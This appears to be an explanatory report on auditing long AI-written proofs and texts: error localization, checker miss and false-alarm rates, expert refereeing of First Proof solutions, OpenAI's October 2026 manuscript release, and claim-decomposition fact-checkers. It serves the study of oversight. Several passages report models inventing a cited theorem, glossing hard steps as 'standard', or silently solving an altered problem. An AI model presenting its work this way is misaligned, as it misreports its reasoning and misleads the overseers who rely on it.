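# Auditing long machine-generated arguments that mix sound and unsound steps

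## What it means to audit a mixed argument, and why length makes it hard

Auditing an argument means searching it for the places where the reasoning fails. The need for this has grown as AI systems write longer arguments. A language model can now produce a mathematical proof, a physics derivation or a policy analysis of several hundred steps, nearly all of them correct, and the few bad steps look much like the good ones. A single bad step can be enough to invalidate the result. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three mathematics manuscripts written by one of its models because of a sign error. The overseer, whoever has to decide whether to rely on such a text, can ask for a verdict on the whole argument, but usually also needs error localization, a statement of where the argument goes wrong.

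### An argument with one bad step

The argument below is meant to prove that p² − 1 is a multiple of 24 for every prime p greater than 3. The claim is true (for example, 5² − 1 = 24 and 7² − 1 = 48), but one of the argument's eight steps is unsound.

| Step | New statement | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p is odd. | p is a prime greater than 3 |
| 2 | p² − 1 = (p − 1)(p + 1). | ordinary algebra |
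| 3 | p − 1 and p + 1 are consecutive even numbers. | Step 1 |
| 4 | (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 4. | Step 3 |
| 5 | Every multiple of 8 is a multiple of 4, so (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 8. | Step 4 |
| 6 | One of p − 1, p and p + 1 is a multiple of 3, and it is not p, so (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 3. | p is a prime greater than 3 |
| 7 | (p − 1)(p + 1) is a multiple of 24, because 8 and 3 share no factor. | Steps 5 and 6 |
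| 8 | p² − 1 is a multiple of 24. | Steps 2 and 7 |

A step is a single inference that draws a new statement from earlier ones, its premises. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines a step's premises as the earlier steps that are sufficient to verify it and all necessary for doing so. Step 7 therefore has Steps 5 and 6 as premises but not Step 4, although Step 4 concerns the same product. Each link from a premise to the step that uses it is a dependency, and together these links form a dependency graph, which has no cycles because a step can only use earlier steps. Step 8 has Step 2 as a premise, and in an argument of 200 steps a premise may come a hundred steps before the step that uses it.

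Step 5 is the bad step. It requires every multiple of 4 to be a multiple of 8, which is false because 12 is a multiple of 4 but not of 8. Only the converse is true. Since Steps 1 to 4 are sound, Step 5 is also the first error, which *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest step that makes a proof mathematically unreliable.

Steps 7 and 8 are harder to classify. Each follows from its premises, but those premises now depend on an unproved statement. Mukherjee and colleagues call this an accumulation error, as distinct from a native error, where the step itself is at fault. Papers treat such steps differently. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) instructs its judge model not to count valid reasoning from an earlier wrong result as an error. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels opening stretches of an argument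 instead of single steps, and once a stretch contains an error, every longer stretch also counts as erroneous. Under that rule, every stretch that includes Step 6 is erroneous, although Step 6 is sound and does not depend on Step 5. In what follows, a step counts as bad only if the step itself is at fault. The dependency graph shows which other steps lose their support because they depend on a bad one.

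Small slips complicate the search for the first error. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 machine-written proofs and separate fatal errors, which break the chain of reasoning, from recoverable ones, which a minor correction would fix. One of these proofs tries to show that the circle is the shortest smooth closed curve around a given area. At Step 5 the model confuses two sign conventions, which is a recoverable error. By Step 9 it has shown that a shortest curve, if there is one, must be a circle. It then concludes that the circle is the shortest, without having shown that a shortest curve exists. An annotator who stopped at the earliest slip would record Step 5 and miss the fatal error at Step 9, which is the first error under the definition from *FaithSieve*.

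### Five kinds of bad step

Researchers' lists of proof errors run to ten types or more. Five are enough for most purposes.

The most obvious kind of unsound step is a false statement. *ProofFlow* (2025) records a line that equates 3a³ − 3a²b − 3ab² + 3b³ with (a² − b²)(a − b), losing a factor of 3, an error anyone can find by substituting numbers. Other false statements are harder to notice because they are phrased confidently. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) examines eight proofs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-tier model. In one of them, the model introduced a false equivalence as "a fundamental result in constructive field theory" and then reasoned correctly from it to a wrong answer.

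A true statement may fail to follow from its premises. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) gives the example of a writer who concludes from a < b and c < d that a − c < b − d. Starting from 1 < 5 and 0 < 1, this reasoning gives 1 < 4, which is true, but starting from 1 < 2 and 0 < 5, it gives 1 < −3, which is false. The auditor has to check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, because a conclusion reached by a bad step may well appear in a textbook. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also found models making the similar mistake of applying a real theorem where its conditions do not hold.

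A missing case is an omission, so there may be no wrong words to find. Step 6 in the example would have this fault if it covered only primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and left out those that leave 2. *ProofFlow* includes an argument that treats an expression as quadratic and fails when a quantity Y is zero, because the expression is then no longer quadratic.

A writer reverses a condition by treating "if A then B" as "if B then A". Step 5 contains this error, and so does the circle proof, where the writer infers that the circle is shortest because it has a property that any shortest curve must have.

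Lastly, a term can shift its meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives a stock example, in which death is happiness because both are "the end of life". "End" means finish when applied to death and purpose when applied to happiness. Models do something similar with technical objects. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee report that in answers to First Proof, a set of ten research questions from working mathematicians, some runs replaced the special polynomials in a question with related but different ones and solved the altered problem instead. Each line can look right under one meaning of the term, so a reader finds the fault only by comparing two lines that may be far apart.

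Some arguments fail without containing a wrong line. In another First Proof answer, the model correctly smoothed a surface near each of its corners but never checked that the local pieces fit together. An auditor can still locate such a gap at the first step that relies on the unproved claim.

The kinds of fault in an argument matter when choosing how to check it. When Kong and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as a checker, it accepted 112 flawed proofs. The overlooked fault was an unjustified leap in 51 of them and a false mathematical fact in only 5. These counts partly reflect how common each fault was in the test, so they do not establish that leaps are harder to spot. Still, a checker that only looks up facts would miss many of these faults.

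### True conclusions from broken arguments

The theorem is true even though step 5 is bad. Logicians call an argument valid if true premises would guarantee its conclusion, and sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* gives an invalid argument in which every line is true: every pope lives at the Vatican, John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. Finding a flaw in an argument removes its support for the conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true.

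Machine-written solutions also reach right answers through false steps, but less tidily. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model that wrote a wrong equation, solved it to get x = −827, and on the next line gave the correct answer, x = 73. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) measured how often right answers come with faulty reasoning, using 237 solutions to hard physics questions from three frontier models. In 130 the answer was right and the reasoning clean, in 83 the answer was wrong, and in 24 the answer was right but at least one step was false. Those 24 are about one in six of the right answers, and a checker that compares only final answers would pass them all. The researchers labelled the first false step rather than the step most responsible for the answer, so in some of the 24 the false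 step may be a remark that the rest of the solution doesn't use.

### Why the location matters

The obvious reason to locate a bad step is to repair it. An overseer who knows only that the proof is flawed has to reread all of it, but one who knows that Step 5 is bad can replace it in one line: of two consecutive even numbers, one is a multiple of 4, so their product is a multiple of 8. Steps 7 and 8 then hold as written.

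Locating the first mistake is also useful in training. Developers commonly let a model attempt a problem several times and reward the attempts that end in the right answer. *Save the Good Prefix* (2026) points out that this gives correct early steps in a failed attempt the same credit as the wrong later ones. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a teacher model to find the first mistake in each failed attempt and penalizes only what comes from there on. If one attempt in four succeeds, the standard method, GRPO, gives every word of a failed attempt a score of about −0.58. *Cliff* applies that score from the first mistake onward and zero before it, then shifts all scores so that they average zero. Across 12 settings in mathematics and coding, the method did 7% better than GRPO. The location did not have to be exact. Even when given a correct solution, the weaker teacher models placed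 the mistake an average of three to four sentences away from where human experts did.

Knowing where the error is also lets the overseer see which conclusions fail. In the example, Steps 7 and 8 fail with Step 5, but Step 6 still holds, and so does the smaller result that p² − 1 is a multiple of 3. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) similarly instructs checkers to skip the steps that rely on a chain-breaking error but still examine any independent part, such as another case of the same proof. In a long report with several recommendations, locating the error can determine whether the reader discards one recommendation or all of them.

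### Measuring a checker

A checker, human or machine, flags some steps and passes the rest. The convention throughout is that an error is the positive case, so a true flag is a flag on a real error. Three rates describe the result:

- The miss rate is the share of real errors that the checker fails to flag. Recall is one minus the miss rate.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of sound steps that the checker wrongly flags. For verdicts on whole arguments, it is the share of sound arguments.
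- Precision is the share of flags that point to a real error.

Papers differ on which case they count as positive. Kong and colleagues treat a valid proof as the positive case, so their "false positive" is a flawed proof that the checker accepted, which this report calls a miss.

Two further measures apply to whole arguments. Binary accuracy is the share of arguments that the checker correctly sorts into sound and flawed. Exact accuracy also requires the checker to identify the first error in each flawed argument. Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on 350 olympiad-style proofs, asking it to read each one and answer directly. Its binary accuracy was 88.3% and its exact accuracy was 72.3%. For the remaining 16% of proofs, the model correctly rejected the proof but identified the wrong step as the first error. On 200 university-level proofs, its binary accuracy was 87% and its exact accuracy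 was 75%.

Rejecting a bad argument for a bad reason deserves little credit. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) argue in *FindTheFlaws* that studies of oversight have focused on whether judges reach the right verdict and neglected whether they find the real problem. A judge who rejects bad arguments for bad reasons may be relying on surface cues, which may stop working on harder material.

Exact accuracy is also a flawed measure because people disagree about where an error occurs. In a pilot by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators read 18 solutions. Pairs of annotators agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, or 64% if choices one step apart counted as agreement. Low exact accuracy may therefore reflect problems with the reference labels as much as problems with the checker.

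### Two hundred steps

The longer an argument is, the more likely it is to contain an error. A writer who has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independently of the others, makes two errors in 200 steps on average and produces an argument with no errors only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). *Hard2Verify* (2025) shows the same compounding on difficult mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct. The first error can also be far from the start. In the failed solutions that *InT* (2026) examined, more than 60% of first errors came after the 50th step.

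Suppose a checker that catches 90% of bad steps and wrongly flags 5% of good ones is given an argument of 200 steps, 2 of them bad.

- Expected true flags: 2 × 0.90 = 1.8.
- Expected false flags: 198 × 0.05 = 9.9.
- Precision: 1.8 ÷ (1.8 + 9.9), or about 15%.
- Chance of catching both errors, if misses are independent: 0.90 × 0.90 = 81%.

The overseer receives about a dozen flags, ten of them wrong, and there is still a 19% chance that the checker missed at least one error. The same checker would have a precision of about 72% on the eight-step example, because precision falls as errors become rarer, and one step in eight is bad there, compared with one in a hundred here.

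If one flag is enough to reject the whole argument, this checker also rejects many sound arguments. It passes a flawless eight-step argument 66% of the time and a flawless 200-step argument about once in 28,500 times. Yeadon and colleagues reported their step-by-step condition separately from their other results partly because its false alarms accumulate with length in this way.

Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.9% would raise precision to 50%, but the chance of missing at least one of the two errors would still be 19%. Adding a second checker of the same quality, and looking at every step that either one flags, raises the chance of catching both errors to 98% if the checkers' misses are independent, which is doubtful for similar models. It also roughly doubles the false flags, to about 19, and lowers precision to 9%.

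## Expert reading without tools

The simplest checker is a person who knows the field. The expert works through the argument as written, with pen and paper, and writes a report that lists the faults and usually gives a verdict. To be worth using, any other method has to find more errors than the expert does, or as many for less money. The share of errors that experts find is hard to measure, because nobody knows the total in most real arguments. Researchers have therefore compared several experts on the same text, or inserted errors and counted how many the readers reported.

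### How mathematicians read a proof

In *How Mathematicians Determine If an Argument Is a Valid Proof* (2008), Keith Weber, who studies mathematics education, observed eight mathematicians judging purported proofs. They tended to check the structure first, looking at what the argument assumed, what it had to show, and whether its method could get from one to the other. Then they checked the individual lines, and when a line was not obvious, they wrote out a small proof of it, reasoned about it informally, or tried it on examples. A reader who tries Step 5 of the earlier proof on the number 12 finds the error within seconds. Examples are less reliable for finding a missing case, because the numbers the reader tries may all belong to cases the proof covers.

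Weber and Mejía-Ramos (2011), in *Why and How Mathematicians Read Proofs*, interviewed nine mathematicians about reading published work. Some of that reading is line by line, and some is modular, meaning that the reader breaks the proof into blocks and asks what each contributes. Mathematicians also rely on authority, trusting a proof partly because other competent people have read it. The first reader of a model's proof can't do this, because nobody has vetted it yet. Weber's earlier study also found that mathematicians read an argument differently depending on whether a student or a colleague wrote it. A model's proof is hard to place in either category because it reads like a colleague's work but may contain the kinds of mistakes students make.

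Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of 12 mathematicians and 18 beginning undergraduates as they judged short arguments. The students spent a larger share of their time on formulas. The mathematicians looked back and forth more between consecutive lines, which suggests that they were looking for the unstated reason that leads from one line to the next. Inglis and Alcock saw no sign that the mathematicians first skimmed the whole proof, but Weber and Mejía-Ramos disputed that reading of the data the following year. Experts report skimming, but how regularly they do it is unsettled.

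The 12 mathematicians also disagreed about whether some of the arguments were valid, even though the arguments were short. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos, Weber and Alcock followed this up in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs* (2013), asking 109 research mathematicians to judge a single argument from undergraduate calculus. Roughly a quarter accepted it and the rest rejected it. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. The mathematicians who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it.

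A quarter of the experts accepted the argument, but most of them had not missed the fault. When the researchers showed them a reason that others had given for rejecting the argument, most did not change their minds, because they knew of the gap and thought the proof could stand with it. When two experts disagree, then, one may have overlooked something, or they may want different amounts of detail. The overseer can reduce disagreement about detail by saying beforehand how large a gap counts as an error, but this does not help with errors that a reader misses.

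### Planted errors in peer review

Medical journals have measured how often expert peer reviewers fail to report errors. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent the same three papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, after inserting nine major and five minor errors of method into each paper.

| Paper | Major errors reported, on average | Miss rate |
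|---|---|---|
| First, before any training | 2.58 of 9 | 71% |
| Second | 2.71 of 9 | 70% |
| Third | 3.0 of 9 | 67% |

The error reviewers reported most often was biased randomization, where a trial claims to assign patients to treatments by chance but does not. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. A favourable review was therefore weak evidence that the paper was free of this error, which is among the most serious a trial can have.

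Training helped slightly, and only for a short time. After the first paper, the researchers randomly assigned the reviewers to a face-to-face course, a self-teaching package or no training. *Effects of Training on Quality of Peer Review* (2004), an earlier report on the same experiment, gives the results by group. On the second paper, the two trained groups reported an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors and the untrained group 2.13, so even the best group left out 65% of the major errors. About six months later, on the third paper, the advantage was no longer apparent.

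Older trials found similar results. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn put eight weaknesses into a paper, and the 221 reviewers who responded commented on an average of two. In the same year, Baxt and colleagues sent an invented manuscript to reviewers for an emergency medicine journal and received 203 reviews. About two-thirds of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions. This is a single unsound step at the end of the argument, and what readers take away from the paper depends on it.

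These rates probably overstate how many flaws experts fail to see. A reviewer who has found two fatal flaws has good reason to stop looking, and may not write down a third even after noticing it. Medical papers also differ from proofs, in which each line is supposed to follow strictly from earlier ones. But an overseer who sends out a machine-written report and asks for an opinion is running ordinary peer review, and the best available estimate of its miss rate is near 70%. Asking the reader to list every fault and its location is a different task and may well produce better results.

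Adding a second or third reviewer would still leave many errors unreported. If each reviewer had an independent 29% chance of reporting each error, two would together report 50% of the errors and three would report 64%. It would take seven to reach 90%. The real percentages would be lower because reviewers are likely to report some of the same errors, such as biased randomization.

### Refereeing machine-written proofs

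First Proof, the project behind the research questions mentioned earlier, offers the best view of experts reading proofs by AI systems. Mathematicians contribute problems that they have solved but not published, so no model can have seen the solutions. For the first set, in February 2026, the organizers left the grading to public discussion. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and posted its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, the company wrote in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it had at first thought its attempt at Problem 2 was likely correct, but now believed it was incorrect because of the organizers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians. Based on expert feedback, OpenAI thought five of the other attempts had a high chance of being correct, and several more were still under review.

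The second set, in June, was formally refereed. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, ran four AI systems on ten new problems and obtained 39 solutions of up to 12 pages each (one system returned no answer to one problem). They recruited 30 referees, three for each problem, and hid the name of the system that produced each solution. Two or three referees read each solution, most of them at a two-day meeting at Harvard, and the editors then gave it one of four verdicts.

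| Verdict | Meaning | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreement is about style | 5 |
| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct, or poor exposition or citations | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw that takes significant work to repair | 3 |
| Reject | The strategy is not clearly salvageable | 19 |

Some referees were unsure where one category ended and the next began, which is the disagreement over standards that Inglis and colleagues had found. The editors gave them a practical test for any solution with a mathematical error or gap. The solution needed minor revisions if the referee was confident that a competent mathematician could fix the error or gap and that nobody would need to review the fix. Otherwise it needed major revisions. An overseer could use this test on any long argument, since it sorts faults by how much further checking they will require.

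Under these rules, the referees mostly agreed with each other. For at least 21 of the 39 solutions, the editors' summaries record the same recommendation from every referee who gave one. They record an open split on two solutions, both times between neighbouring verdicts. One referee called a solution flawless where another wanted minor revisions, and a second group argued over whether a proof with a large gap deserved rejection or major revisions. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used a stricter count when it built a test set from the same reports. It dropped one system's solutions and those on which referees disagreed, leaving 16 proofs, 13 flawed and 3 correct. That is a little over half of the roughly 30 solutions from the other systems.

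The referees' agreement doesn't show that they missed few errors, because nobody planted the errors and nobody knows how many remain. The referees were also not fully independent, since they worked at the same meeting and could ask each other mathematical questions for clarification, although the editors told them to make their own judgments. Still, the reports show what a specialist can find in a text that looks finished.

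One solution concerned whether a random process settles into a unique long-run distribution. The model cited a theorem as holding for every starting point, which it had called the key point of the proof, but the theorem holds only for almost every starting point. The editors thought a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. In another solution, the model quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by the problem's author and deduced the result from it in a few lines. The paper contains no such theorem, and the invented one was essentially the statement to be proved. All three referees caught this. A third solution rested on a false lemma, and the referees constructed an explicit counterexample.

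Abouzaid and colleagues also noticed that the systems often worked through the routine parts in great detail and then passed quickly over the hardest step, sometimes citing "standard arguments" or a paper that did not contain the claimed result. An expert who spends equal time on every line will spend most of it on lines that were never in doubt. The structural reading that Weber described works better here, because the reader first identifies the hardest step and then checks whether the proof deals with it.

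Poor writing made solutions harder to read even when the mathematics was right. One referee found a correct proof hard to check line by line because its technical arguments were interleaved and unmotivated. Another correct solution left out which of several frameworks its central calculation used, so the referees had to work this out. No solution to the two most geometric problems included a figure.

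### What the reading costs

Running ChatGPT 5.5 Pro once on each of the ten problems cost $117. The three systems that ran models inside more elaborate procedures cost between about $1,000 and $4,800. Abouzaid and colleagues do not give the referees' hours, but we can estimate them roughly. Thirty people for two days is 60 expert-days, and 39 solutions with two or three referees each make between 78 and 117 reports. If the referees did all their reading at the meeting, each report took between half and three-quarters of a working day, so a solution that cost about $12 to generate took at least a full day of specialists' time to judge.

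Repairing an argument takes even more time. One referee estimated that an expert would need between two days and a week to rewrite a solution about von Neumann algebras, although its approach was correct. The referees of the proof that drew both a rejection and a request for major revisions spent a long time trying to fill the gap themselves, and they had some ideas but didn't find a proof.

For the third set, released in October 2026, the organizers changed the scoring to discourage submissions that would waste referees' time. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) reports that an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank or openly partial one received zero for correctness. The scale ran from −1 to 1, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), and two or three referees again read each submission. The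 best of the five systems, ProofCouncil, had nine of its ten answers judged correct, and GPT-6 Astra had seven. Siege, built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. Declining spared the referees from reading as many as five wrong proofs. The rule works only if a system can tell when it has failed, but it gives developers a reason to build systems that can.

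### OpenAI's October 2026 release

First Proof had three specialists lined up for every problem. OpenAI had no such arrangement when it published a far larger body of work on 6 October 2026. Its 722 manuscripts, written by an unreleased model, report progress on 372 problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI claims full solutions for 63% of the 372 and solutions of special cases for another 27%. They estimate, very roughly, that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

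The three withdrawals mentioned earlier came the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that, according to the company's announcement, the sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. This is the same pattern as Steps 5, 7 and 8 in the earlier example, but spread over separate papers. A referee who received only one of the two dependent papers could have checked every line and found nothing wrong, because the error was in a result the paper took from elsewhere.

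OpenAI's change log also lists revisions to 14 other manuscripts. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 (2026) reports in *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* that these included repaired proofs, corrected statements, clearer assumptions and dependencies, and one outdated citation. A spokesperson told reporters that the company corrects errors when it can and withdraws a paper when it cannot, and called this the normal, iterative course of research. Leech and colleagues also consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics.

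In total, OpenAI had changed or withdrawn 17 of the 722 manuscripts, or 2.4%, within about two days. This figure covers only faults that someone found and OpenAI acknowledged in that time, so it is not the error rate. Several of the 14 revisions also fixed wording or references rather than reasoning. The true share of flawed manuscripts could be much higher, and people would have to read them to find it.

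A large part of the release had another safeguard. Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 remaining manuscripts, about 42%, in the proof assistant Lean. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The overall percentage does not show how many of the 17 changed manuscripts were among those formalized. About 419 papers had no check on their main result except reading. At the pace of the First Proof referees, having two experts read each of these papers would take between 400 and 650 expert-days in total. This estimate assumes that the papers are of similar length and that each field has enough specialists, though some fields have very few.

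Mathematicians' reactions suggest that this reading will be slow to happen. According to Signal Desk's summary of a report by *The Verge*, more than three dozen of them described the release in words such as "overwhelming" and "surreal", and making sense of it is expected to take years. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that even the mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". An association of professional mathematicians objected that nobody in the field had asked for the work and urged colleagues to stop cooperating with the company. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, reposted its statement.

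Some of the experts best placed to read these manuscripts have declined. One manuscript claimed to show that the Partition Principle, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, does not imply the Axiom of Choice. Within a day, several people asked the set theorist Asaf Karagila about the result because he is known for his interest in that problem. He wrote that he had not read the Lean proof and did not intend to. In November, in *Blog posts from 2026*, he reported that most mathematicians he had talked to were in no rush to read the papers, and that some were debating whether to decipher them at all. A month after their release, most of these manuscripts had no expert who had agreed to read them, so the rate at which experts miss errors did not yet matter for them.

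## Splitting a text into claims that can be checked separately

When no expert is free to read a long text, an overseer can have a machine check it piece by piece. Claim decomposition splits the text into short statements, often called atomic claims, and compares each one with a source such as Wikipedia or web search results. Researchers developed the method to measure how often chatbots get facts wrong, and it suits texts that consist mostly of facts. Arguments are harder to check this way because they also depend on the connections between statements, most of which are lost when the text is split.

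### From paragraph to score

This short paragraph contains one factual error:

> Emmy Noether was a German mathematician of rare genius. She studied at Erlangen and received her doctorate in 1907. She later moved to the United States, where she taught at Harvard University.

A model first splits the sentences into claims. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, here by replacing "she" with Noether's name, and drops whatever no source could confirm or refute, such as "of rare genius". The system then looks up evidence for each remaining claim, and a model compares the claim with the evidence and labels the claim.

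| Claim | Label |
|---|---|
| Emmy Noether was German. | Supported |
| Emmy Noether was a mathematician. | Supported |
| Emmy Noether studied at Erlangen. | Supported |
| Emmy Noether received her doctorate in 1907. | Supported |
| Emmy Noether moved to the United States. | Supported |
| Emmy Noether taught at Harvard University. | Unsupported |

The last stage combines the labels. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known formula:

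f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ I[C supports a], summed over every claim a in A

Here y is the text, A is the list of its claims, |A| is the number of claims and C is the chosen source. The term I[...] is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. For the Noether paragraph, f(y) = 5/6, or about 83%. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The formula gives every claim the same weight and assumes that nobody would dispute the labels and that the source does not contradict itself.

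An average is useful for comparing models, but an overseer who relies on a passage needs a stricter rule. *CREDENCE* (2026) rejects a compound claim if the evidence refutes any part of it, and calls it uncertain if any part lacks enough evidence. When a model judges a compound claim as a whole, strong evidence for some parts can hide the evidence against another.

### FActScore and SAFE

Min and colleagues first had people calculate the score by hand for biographies of 183 people, written by three systems of the time, InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. One group of annotators corrected a machine's split of each biography into claims, and another checked every claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies scored 58%. When two people labelled the same biography, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system. The work cost $4 per biography, or 10 to 15 cents per claim.

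They then automated the process, using one model to split the text and another to label each claim with the help of passages from Wikipedia. The best version for each system came within two percentage points of the human score, but the labels on individual claims were much less reliable. On PerplexityAI's biographies, one version was only 0.1 points from the human score because its mistakes in each direction cancelled out, but its F1 on unsupported claims was only 51. F1 combines precision and recall, and a checker scores about 51 if it misses half of the errors and half of its flags are wrong. The best labeller, ChatGPT with retrieved passages, had an F1 of between 66 and 88, and most of its mistakes were unsupported claims that it labelled as supported. An automatic score can therefore rank models correctly without reliably identifying which sentences are wrong.

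SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei and colleagues, 2024), checks claims against Google Search instead of Wikipedia. It extracts claims with nearly the same prompt as FActScore, rewrites vague references, removes claims judged irrelevant, then sends Google several queries about each remaining claim. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Metropolitansky and Larson reused SAFE's labelling prompt in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) because its labels had closely matched those of human annotators.

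*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) estimated that, with GPT-4, the instructions for SAFE's rewriting and relevance stages alone cost about $1.70 per 100 claims. That is well below the price of FActScore's human checkers, but it leaves out extraction, searching and labelling. The paper also found that the relevance stage removed some claims that a search could have checked.

### VeriScore and Claimify

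Song and colleagues objected mainly that FActScore and SAFE extract everything, including personal remarks such as "My grandpa assembled a TV." Their system, VeriScore, keeps only claims that describe a single event or state and that a search could plausibly settle. It reads up to three sentences before the one it is splitting and one after, which lets it fill in names without a separate rewriting stage. It then uses each claim as a search query. In 360 comparisons, human raters preferred VeriScore's claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. Running VeriScore on 400 responses with OpenAI's models cost $1,038, or about $2.60 per response, so Song and colleagues also trained smaller open models to do the work. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, run with GPT-5, as its main measure.

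When a claim lacks support, the evidence is usually inconclusive rather than contradictory. Annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found that 176 were supported, 9 were contradicted, and 135 could not be settled either way. VeriScore labels the last two groups "unsupported", so an overseer who treats every such label as an error will raise many false alarms.

Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft, adds a stage for handling ambiguous sentences. In one of their examples, a sentence about AI advancing both renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at two companies could mean that each company made progress in both fields or in only one. If the surrounding text resolves the ambiguity, Claimify rewrites the sentence to state the intended meaning. Otherwise it drops the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. It also brackets any words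 it inferred from context, so readers can see what the model added.

### Errors that splitting introduces

Metropolitansky and Larson used GPT-4o to run four methods on answers from Microsoft Copilot, and measured the errors that occurred before any claim was labeled. The fourth method, DnD, from *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024), splits and rewrites claims in a single prompt.

| Method | Claims that do not follow from the text | Checkable details lost | Claims whose verdict changes with fuller context |
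|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 1.0% | 12.4% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 0.8% | 43.9% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 3.4% | 12.6% | 12.5% |
| DnD | 10.9% | 7.8% | 13.0% |

Lost details matter most to an auditor, because no later stage can flag an error in a claim that the splitter never produced. If errors are spread evenly through the text and the later stages catch 80% of those that reach them, the total miss rate would be about 30% with Claimify and 55% with VeriScore. DnD loses the least, but about one in nine of its claims contains something that is not in the text.

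The last column shows the effect of removing context. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, John Smith supports government regulations in a podcast episode on electric vehicles, and the splitter reduces this to "John Smith supports government regulations." A search may then find that he opposes regulation in another field, leading the checker to reject a claim that was true in its original context. Such mismatches affected 11% to 14% of claims with every method, whether the evidence came from Google or Bing.

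Putting context back into a claim can also make a true claim false. Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze give the example of a text that wrongly places Quentin Tarantino among the influential directors of the 1930s. The fragment "He was a director" is true, but rewriting can turn it into "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director", which is false. The checker then rejects a claim about his profession because of an error about his dates.

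Splitting too finely adds claims that nobody needs to check. SAFE split one sentence about Longwood House, Napoleon's last home, into four overlapping claims, the first of which was "Longwood House is a place." Trivial claims like this raise the score without making the text more accurate. They also give the checker more chances to raise a false alarm. At the 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, a sound sentence split into four claims gets at least one flag 19% of the time.

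The choice of splitter can therefore change the score greatly. If a splitter combines Noether's nationality with her profession, and her university with her doctorate, the Noether paragraph has four claims, three of them supported, and its score falls from 83% to 75%. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) tried several splitters on the same machine-written biographies. The average number of claims that the original sentences supported ranged from 20 to 42 per biography. In *DnDScore*, Wanner and colleagues also varied how they rewrote and labelled the claims, and the average score for one fixed set of biographies ranged from 33% to 61.5%. A score means little unless the splitter and prompt are reported with it.

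Recent hand checks have found fewer faults. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 extracted claims and found one that misstated the text and 13 that did not make sense alone. *VetScore* (2026), which covers answers to veterinary questions, reports mostly minor problems in 11 of 120 split passages. Correcting them changed the average score by only 0.006. These checks cover answers to factual questions, so they are weak evidence of how well models split a long argument.

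### Whether splitting helps at all

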